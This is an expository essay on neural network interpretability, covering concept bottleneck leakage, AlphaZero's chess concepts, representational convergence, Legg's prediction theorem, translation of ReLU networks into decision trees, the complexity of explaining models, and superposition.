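A neuron in a bottleneck outputs a number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the neuron for "black wings" gives 0.90 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both values count as yes, so the concept is perfectly accurate. But f can learn to use 0.97 to predict a raven, and joint training rewards g for producing the difference. Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its neuron for "young".

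The name on such a neuron is misleading even though the network does represent the concept it names. Translating the neuron into a yes-or-no symbolic variable for black wings also fails. That variable would have the same value for the crow and the raven, so anything computed from it would be the same for both, whereas moving the neuron from 0.90 to 0.97 changes which species the network identifies.

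Margeloiu (2021) raised an early doubt about these models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, which traced neurons' outputs back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains the problem with two terms from information theory. A representation of a concept is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about the concept, and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. Training a neuron to predict its concept accurately makes it sufficient but does not require it to be minimal.

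One can measure leakage by comparing the neuron with the true concept. If the predicted value of "black wings" contains more information about the species than the true value does, the extra information must have leaked in. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calls this concept-task leakage, and applies the same idea to pairs of concepts that contain more information about each other than they should. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage, where zero means none. Two more elaborate designs, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not have helped it. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer.

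These scores come from a single training run of each design, and such estimates are generally fragile. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) checked their own measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

One way to prevent leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.97. But the leaked information is often useful, because f may need something that is missing from the list of concepts. Leakage in such cases is a sign that the list is too short for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several designs give f a second route to the input for this reason, and that closing the route can badly reduce accuracy.

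### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A list of 112 attributes is enough for birds but far too short for general text. One approach is to add named concepts to a language model that has already been trained. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a method that inserts a layer whose dimensions correspond to concepts, which it selects by searching an existing catalog. The method largely preserves the original model's performance.

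Madsen and colleagues instead built the concepts in from the start. They had software tag millions of documents, merged hundreds of millions of tags into just over 33,000 concepts, and used these to annotate more than a trillion words and word fragments of text. They then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, to recognize the concepts and to use them in its predictions. Just before the output, the model's activation vector splits into three parts, and the score of every candidate word is an exact sum:

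score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are slots that training may fill with anything. There are about 100,000 of them, three times the number of named concepts. Using five times the number of named concepts instead brought no measurable gain.

The loss in ability was moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller test models, the penalty for including the concepts didn't grow with scale, and the concepts became easier to recognize and more closely aligned with their labels.

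Measured by size of contribution, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the scores and the remainder for 12.4%. The first figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the 33,000 named ones contributed. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues asked another language model to rate how well the words that a concept most promotes fit its label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept could do well on this test and still leak information that its label doesn't mention, because the judging model was shown only the most promoted words. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the general risk of leakage with the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum would still state that concept's effect on the output correctly, but the label would be incomplete.

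The sum also covers only the last step. Ordinary network layers compute which concepts are present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the entire model. Still, Steerling-8B is good evidence for the reply to Wentworth, because it is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and part of it became much easier to read once people had chosen some of its concepts.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

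A fixed list of human concepts can also leave out things people don't know. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of a game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Perhaps the move relied on a concept that no person had.

Its successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) shows that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be computed accurately from its activations. That alone doesn't prove that the program uses them, but *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) provides stronger evidence. Researchers found directions for known strategic themes and pushed AlphaZero's activations along them. With a moderate push, it solved more puzzles on those themes.

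The published version of that work, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines it had considered, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They then looked for a direction v that used as few neurons as possible and satisfied

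v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation vector on the preferred line and z⁻ the one on the inferior line. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced a great many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two stages. First, they wanted teachable concepts, so they took an early version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the final version about a concept's positions, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if this improved the early version's play on other positions with the same concept more than training on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they wanted concepts that were new to people, so they kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from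 activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without being told what the concepts were. They solved a set of puzzles, saw the continuations AlphaZero chose in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles built on the same concepts.

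| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

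The concept combines two things players already know how to do, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe any of the concepts in words without oversimplifying them. The 2023 version also reports a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which favored space and active pieces over winning back lost material. After being taught it, he rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black try to hold on to the extra material.

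The scores are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues concede that the teaching may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general improvement by training it on random positions, but they gave no grandmaster random puzzles for comparison. The filters also selected for teachable concepts, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

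The new concepts were directions in the network, just as the known ones were. This matters for whether the difference is one of complexity or of kind, because a symbolic model could give each new concept a variable. People lacked a word for that variable and enough examples to understand what it stood for.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for the concepts that machines learn. Their premise is that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. Researchers might label a neuron "sentiment" because it tracks the mood of a text fairly well, but what it tracks probably differs from sentiment in systematic ways that the label hides. With a new word, such as *sentiment* with a subscript M for "machine", researchers would be less likely to assume that they already know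 what they have found. McDermott wanted programmers to use names like G0034 for much the same reason.

A new word also has to have a useful level of detail. We have no word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table because nobody would reuse it, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys almost no information. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete wiring diagram of a network to a word for the chairs' placement, and a test of its outputs alone to "thing".

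Their experiment added new words to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the new word's list, on examples of preferred responses, leaving the rest of the model fixed. One new word made the model keep its answers to a desired length, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard for a good response, which lets people see what meets that standard. These demonstrations are modest. The first two words carry human concepts to the model, which is easier than carrying the model's concepts to people, and steering a model with a word doesn't require anyone to understand what the word represents in the model.

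Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words might capture any machine concept, but they think it would be too cumbersome to use. If we replaced "house" with a description every time, for example, we would struggle to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". If such a description always exists, the difference between our concepts and the machine's is one of complexity. Hewitt and colleagues don't show that one always exists, and they hold that people must learn new concepts as well as new words.

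### Do good learners converge on the same concepts?

This would matter less if training tended to produce human concepts anyway, and Wentworth himself expects that it often will. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference to things far away, and the little that does is the same for every observer. For example, the position of each leaf on a tree need not matter to someone walking past, or to a bird or a camera. Very different learners should therefore settle on many of the same concepts, including "tree".

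Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

Researchers test this by giving two models the same items and comparing the activations. They compare relations among the items rather than individual neurons, because rotating a model's activation space would change every neuron's values but preserve those relations. A *neighborhood* measure compares which items lie closest to each other in each model. If a photograph of a crow has ravens and blackbirds as its nearest neighbors in both models, the crow's neighborhoods match. A *global* measure, such as centered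 kernel alignment (CKA), compares the entire pattern of similarities among the items.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although it adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. But larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, particularly if researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that any remaining agreement had to be accidental, and using the resulting scores as a baseline. After the correction, agreement on which items are neighbors still grew with model size, but global similarity, which also depends on how far apart the items are, largely stopped growing.

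This correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so they consider global convergence an open question. This doesn't affect the agreement about neighbors.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, gives grounds for skepticism. The models resembled one another mainly in the layers that process the input, and much less in those that lead to a decision. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Training made them less alike, with a CKA similarity of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Two untrained networks may be similar only because neither has done much to its input, but the comparison shows that a high score need not reflect anything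 the models have learned.

Even if models agreed perfectly on distances, this wouldn't determine which directions are the concepts, because the rotated and unrotated versions of a and b have identical distances. Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people or with reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and proposes the safer claim that models may share a statistical picture of whatever produced their data.

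People produced the data that language models learn from. Hill makes this point about word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The vectors for "king", "male" and "female" can be combined to land near "queen", which she finds unsurprising because human writing already contained that structure. AlphaZero is a fairer test because it learned only from the rules of chess and its own games. Many human concepts appeared in it anyway, which suggests that the game itself favors them. Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans came from late in its training, when it was already far stronger than any grandmaster.

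## How large the symbolic equivalent of a network would be

A network might contain too many concepts for anyone to read, even if people had a word for each one. The sprinkler model has five variables, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Some researchers attribute this difficulty to the design of neural networks and hope for a clearer alternative. Others think that any system containing as much knowledge about the world would be about as hard to read.

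### The dispute over inscrutable matrices

A network stores its weights in *matrices*, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In a 2022 tweet, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, complained about systems made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers and doubted that humans could align them. "Giant inscrutable matrices" became a stock phrase, often used to suggest that researchers should build AI from something else.

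The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that there is probably nothing better than matrices to build AI from. A language model learns from text on every subject, so its weights have to encode an understanding of more or less everything. Any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to encode this too, and 1a3orn predicted with high confidence that it would also be very hard to interpret at first. Matrices even have some advantages over brains. A network's units work in step, and anyone with the file can read every weight, whereas neurons fire at different times and even one connection is difficult to measure. 1a3orn also cites successes in interpreting networks, such as an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

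No one has built a model that predicts text this well without a neural network, so we can't test the prediction directly. Steven Byrnes, who had compared models with 5 and 5,000 unlabeled parameters, made a similar argument in 2025 in response to *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay by the researcher Cole Wyeth. Byrnes imagined trying to build an AI with readable source code that knows tires are usually black. If programmers write that fact into the code, they also have to write that some tires are other colors, that muddy tires don't look black, and so on for every other subject, until the code is too long to understand. If they leave such facts out, they have to write a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm may be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and the resulting model is still hard to understand.

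Byrnes doubted that a different format would help, because an unlabeled causal diagram with 175 billion arrows would contain entries such as "node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034". He also doubted that a much smaller network could hold enough knowledge. The average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a network with 175,000 weights would have fewer than nine per word, and those weights would also have to store facts about things such as tires.

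One could reply on Yudkowsky's behalf that he wanted people to understand the procedure that uses the facts, and never expected them to read all the facts. In a system understood this way, one part might turn observations into beliefs, another might choose actions, and a third might score the results. The beliefs could fill a billion entries that nobody had read, and people would still know how the system used them. Language models aren't divided into parts like these, because training puts their knowledge and their decision-making into the same weights. The distinction between facts and procedure seems to be the best reply to Byrnes and 1a3orn, because the complexity of the world explains why the store of facts is so large but not why the procedure should be hard to find.

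Wyeth's essay gives reasons to expect the procedure to become complicated too, although he calls them intuitive speculation. The algorithms for training and running a transformer, the design behind most language models, are fairly simple, but the trained model is not. Wyeth also notes that a fully compressed file looks like random noise, because any visible pattern could be compressed further. If understanding is a form of compression, a system that understands a lot might look like noise to everyone else. He concludes that an elegant learning algorithm may not make an AI any safer once the AI has turned itself into something that looks like noise. His most rigorous argument is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

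### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. He measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no description of them is shorter than the full list. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes no mistakes from some point on.

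The theorem concerns a predictor p that can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. For any such predictor,

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be complex itself.

To prove this, Legg constructs an infinite sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the previous digits. For example, if p first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Because p is wrong every time, it never learns the sequence. But a program can generate the sequence with only a copy of p and an instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. Since p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n. So K(p) + c > n.

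The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity, which no practical system has to do. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences, as Legg himself shows. For example, a very long string of coin flips followed by zeros forever is complex, but a program that always guesses 0 will eventually learn it. It is therefore wrong to cite the theorem, as people sometimes do, as proof that a system can predict complex things only by being equally complex.

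The sequences that require a large predictor are also very unusual. Legg proves that a single short program can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. The remaining sequences are practically impossible to compute, and photographs and ordinary text probably don't contain any. But the short program works by running enormous numbers of other programs, and after 100 digits it could need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if complexity includes computing time, and by that standard the short program is not simple.

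Kolmogorov complexity measures only length, and this limit matters more for readability. Wikipedia is far too long for anyone to remember, but it is easy to use because readers can look up one article at a time. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis gave this example to a reader who thought the theorem ruled out powerful models that people could understand. The theorem also applies to both symbolic and neural predictors, so it can't show that they differ in kind.

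Legg also showed that beyond some level n, predictors that can learn everything up to n exist, but mathematicians working in a fixed formal system can never prove that any particular program is one of them. He estimates that the limit would be around n = 1,000. The result rules out proofs of one extremely general guarantee, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding out how a particular program handles English.

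### Large models that might stay readable

Researchers in probabilistic programming write models as programs that include random choices. In *program synthesis*, a computer searches for a program that explains the data. Some of these researchers expect the resulting models to stay readable because people design the parts that the search combines. For example, a program that generates handwritten characters can be made of pen strokes. One of these researchers named the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as evidence that symbolic models can be both large and readable.

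Byrnes agreed that program-like models would be easier to read than networks, but he expected a program covering the entire world to be perhaps a billion times more complicated than one for handwriting. He also asked who would label a great physicist's private rules of thumb. The three examples don't resolve his objections, because people wrote all three by hand and understood the parts as they wrote them. Program synthesis would have to produce something comparable automatically, and its advocates admit that it is still at an early stage.

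In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Ruthenis proposes the most ambitious plan for doing this, an automatic process that would turn data into a model of the world written in a symbolic language. Reading the model would be like understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook. His evidence that this is possible is that people already understand the world this way. We understand a body as organs, organs as tissues and tissues as cells, and each step is simple enough to keep in mind.

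Ruthenis would find this structure by compression. The shortest exact description of a large body of data would give each piece of information only once, at the most general level where it applies, so it should have a hierarchy like the one from bodies to cells. To keep the process from producing a code people can't read, he would measure length in a language they can, such as Python. A neural network hidden inside the description would add a lot to its length, because every weight would count. He accepts that symbolic methods have been bad at learning, and he requires only the result to be symbolic, not the method used to learn it.

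Wyeth and Ruthenis therefore draw opposite conclusions from compression, and both have a point. Newton's law of gravitation compresses centuries of astronomical tables into one line that students can learn to read. But programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce programs that almost nobody can follow, and Ruthenis expects his models to be somewhat hard to follow in the same way. No one knows which effect would be stronger in a compressed description of the whole world.

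Wyeth, also a critic of the agenda, thought it would need a major revolution in program synthesis and called the goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map". Byrnes argued that there are endless things to learn about the world (even about wrinkles in shirts), so the process would need something like desires to decide what to study. Another reader argued that people can't read their own models of the world, since we can ride a bicycle or recognize a face without being able to explain how.

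No results settle this yet. Ruthenis divided the problem into three parts. He considered the theory for learning abstractions well developed, but he had not yet formalized how to recognize a known abstraction in new data, and he had barely started working out how to divide raw data into suitable samples. He has since said he still lacks a mathematical definition of a well-structured world-model, which is the first of five steps. He gives himself a 50% chance of finishing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. Thomas Larsen, who granted the project $40,000, wrote on its funding page, *synthesizing standalone world models*, that it would probably not succeed but was cheap and would matter a great deal if it did.

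### Turning a network into a decision tree

For one type of symbolic model we don't have to guess, because there is an exact method of translation. Call a ReLU neuron *on* when it passes its weighted sum through and *off* when it gives zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is ordinary addition and multiplication. Take a network with inputs x and y, two ReLU neurons and one output:

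h1 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x − y)

output = 2·h1 − h2

We can replace it with two yes-or-no questions, "Is x + y greater than 1?" and "Is x greater than y?", and a formula for each pair of answers:

| x + y > 1? | x > y? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x + 3y − 2 |
| yes | no | 2x + 2y − 2 |
| no | yes | y − x |
| no | no | 0 |

This is a *decision tree* with four leaves. For x = 2 and y = 1, the network gives 2·2 − 1 = 3, and the first formula gives 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which signals never loop back) has a tree of this kind that gives the same output for every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea to networks used as controllers.

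The number of leaves is the obvious problem. On a plane, each neuron in the first layer draws a line between the inputs that turn it on and those that leave it off. Two lines make at most four regions. A third line can cross both of the others, which adds three regions and makes seven. In general, one layer of n neurons with d inputs divides the space of inputs into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

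regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. With 100 neurons and 10 inputs, this is about 19 trillion. A network of that size with one output has only 1,201 weights and offsets, but someone who read one leaf of the largest possible tree every second would need more than 600,000 years.

Additional layers can make the number grow much faster. Two ReLU neurons can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input continues to 1. Feeding the result into a second such pair gives a graph with two peaks, and a third pair gives four. After 20 pairs, the graph has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, straight pieces. A single layer of 40 neurons could make at most 41.

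These numbers are maximums, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. A million photographs can fall into at most a million of them. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) follows the network through a particular set of decisions and treats each one as a path through a tree. This keeps the tree small, but the tree might be wrong about other inputs.

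Even a complete tree would be a poor translation of the network. If the network takes photographs as input, a typical branch would test whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is above some number, and that test is no easier to name than a neuron. The proof also guarantees only that the tree and the network give the same outputs, whereas a translation into the network's actual variables must also match the network when someone intervenes on those variables.

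### The same function in six notations

The count of 19 trillion leaves also overstates how much there is to know, since the same 1,201 numbers determine all of them. A tree has to list every combination separately. The effect is easiest to see with *parity*, which is whether the number of ones in a list is odd or even. The counting program computed parity for four digits in the same-or-different task.

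With 20 digits, a tree that tests one digit at a time needs 2²⁰ leaves, one for every possible input, because changing any digit changes the answer and the tree must therefore test all 20. A list of rules of the form "if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0 and …, answer odd" needs half as many rules, because only half of the inputs contain an odd number of 1s. But a person would read through the digits and remember whether the count of 1s so far is odd. A computer can do this with 19 uses of XOR, an operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

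A ReLU network can be small as well. Let s be the sum of the digits. Twenty neurons are enough to compute

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

which is 0 when s is even and 1 when it is odd. For s = 3, the terms are 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

| Notation | Size for 20 digits |
|---|---|
| Decision tree with questions about single digits | 1,048,576 leaves |
| List of rules | 524,288 rules |
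| Decision diagram | 39 questions |
| Chain of XOR operations | 19 operations |
| ReLU network | 20 neurons |
| Decision tree with questions about sums | 20 leaves |

A *decision diagram* is like a tree, except that branches can join again. After each digit, the branches with an odd count so far can merge into one, and so can those with an even count. The diagram therefore needs one question about the first digit and two about each of the other 19. The last row describes the kind of tree obtained from the ReLU network, which is small because its questions can refer to the sum.

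A network has no single "symbolic equivalent", and the size of each version depends on what its notation allows. For parity, the size ranges from about 20 to about a million. The short versions are short because they store an intermediate result, such as the sum or whether the count so far is odd. A tree that tests one digit at a time can't store one, so it repeats the rest of the calculation in every branch.

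Converting a tree to a network never causes such an explosion in size. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a three-layer network can compute the same function as any decision tree, with one first-layer neuron for each question. The symbolic program that Smolensky objected to, which has a variable for every neuron, is also not much longer than the network. We would like a program of similar length whose intermediate variables are concepts, such as "the count so far is odd", but these results don't tell us whether a large trained network has one.

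### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

A short model can still be hard to analyze. Nineteen XOR operations are easy to write down, but it can be very hard to work out what a few thousand logical operations of mixed kinds do together. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions.

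Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. One way to explain a rejection would be to give the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. Another would be to give a few facts that guarantee rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as a length of more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. A third would be to say what share of the papers with a certain property the system accepts. Barceló and colleagues turn these into exact questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They study the questions for decision diagrams that never test the same input twice on a path, *perceptrons* (networks with no layers between input and output) and *multilayer perceptrons*, which are ordinary ReLU networks.

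| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

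"Fast" means that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, one can check a proposed solution fast, but no one knows a method that always finds one fast. A *coNP-complete* problem is similarly hard, but one can check a counterexample fast instead of a solution. Mathematicians believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still. These beliefs are unproved and depend on the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

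The first row shows where the differences come from. A perceptron adds up the weights of its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so we can start by changing the inputs that move the total furthest toward the threshold. In a decision diagram, we can work backward from the answers and record the fewest changes needed to get from each question to the other answer. Neither method works in a multilayer network, because changing one input can alter the effect of changing another, so we may have to try a huge number of combinations.

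These results also imply that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can turn every multilayer network into an equivalent decision diagram. With such a method, we could find the smallest change quickly by translating the network first, but finding that change is NP-complete for networks. For some networks, then, the diagram is either enormous or takes very long to find.

Translation can still work for restricted networks. In a *binarized* network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron is either on or off, so a neuron only counts how many of its inputs match a pattern. A neuron that turns on when at least 51 of its 100 inputs match becomes a diagram with fewer than 5,100 questions, because the diagram only has to keep track of the count. A diagram for many neurons may have to keep track of all their counts, and the number of combinations can multiply with each neuron. In *On Tractable Representations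 of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi nevertheless compiled small networks that recognize handwritten digits into diagrams. They could then calculate how many pixels one would have to change to fool each network, and found that this number can differ greatly between two very accurate networks.

Barceló and colleagues take their results as support for the common belief that networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models, but they admit that their measure may not be the right one. It leaves out names and intermediate concepts. It also counts time relative to the size of the model, so a "fast" answer about a diagram with trillions of questions could take years. Finally, it describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze than those mathematicians construct for proofs.

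The table doesn't separate neural models from symbolic ones, either. A perceptron is a neural network, and it is the easiest of the three for the second question. A circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates is fully symbolic, but finding the smallest change that alters its output is also NP-complete. Exact inference in large Bayes nets is hard in the same sense. A model is easy to question because of restrictions on how its parts can interact, and most of the restrictions that help would also prevent it from computing complicated things compactly. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

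Later work has extended the comparison to other questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers the largest change that would leave the answer the same, as when an applicant learns that even a much higher income would not have secured a loan. This too is easier to compute for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares questions about one decision with questions about a model's overall behavior. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts the questions to realistic inputs, which is sensible because most possible arrangements of pixels would never occur in a photograph.

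All of these questions concern a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who want to know how a network works inside often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out some task by itself. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons that might be one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some less demanding searches are feasible, such as finding a circuit that breaks if a certain part is removed, although a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network.

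## How a network stores more concepts than it has neurons

A search through subsets of neurons can also fail because a network may have more concepts than neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports that researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. A network that gave each feature its own neuron would have to be much larger. Superposition avoids this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

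### Nearly perpendicular directions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,000. Many more fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. We measure the *overlap* of two directions by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. This gives 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose we choose a million directions in 1,000 dimensions by giving every entry the same size and flipping a coin for its sign. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.03, and the chance that even one pair overlaps by more than 0.25 is below 3%. For a fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

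When a later layer reads a feature along its direction, it gets the feature's strength plus *interference*, a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If 20 of the million features are active at strength 1, the interference in a reading is typically about 0.14. If 500 are active, it is about 0.7, which makes it hard to tell active features from inactive ones. Superposition therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning each is zero most of the time.

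A nonlinear function can then remove most of the interference. With 20 active features, a later layer can subtract 0.7 from every reading and apply a ReLU. This sets the readings of nearly all inactive features to exactly zero and leaves most active ones above zero.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the requirements as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. In our example, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features out of a million. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 1,000 neurons would have far more states than that, about 10³⁰¹.

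### Training a network to compress its input

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such an arrangement. Their network takes a list x of n features, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Its transpose Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction, and a negative bias b removes small interference. Training minimizes

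L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

When the features are always active (S = 0), the network gives the m most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. A version without the ReLU does this at every level of sparsity. As the features become sparser, the version with the ReLU stores more than m of them. At first it puts some in opposite pairs, so that two features share one dimension. With two dimensions and five equally important features that are each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Features switch abruptly from being absent to sharing a dimension, or from sharing one to having their own. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model.

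### Three features in two dimensions

We can work through the triangle, another shape the network learns, by hand. Place three features on a plane, 120 degrees apart, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of them overlap by −0.5, and no arrangement of three directions on a plane has a smaller largest overlap. With zero bias, the network restores the features as follows:

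| Active at strength 1 | Activation vector | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because its interference with the others is negative and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The error therefore depends on how many features are active at once.

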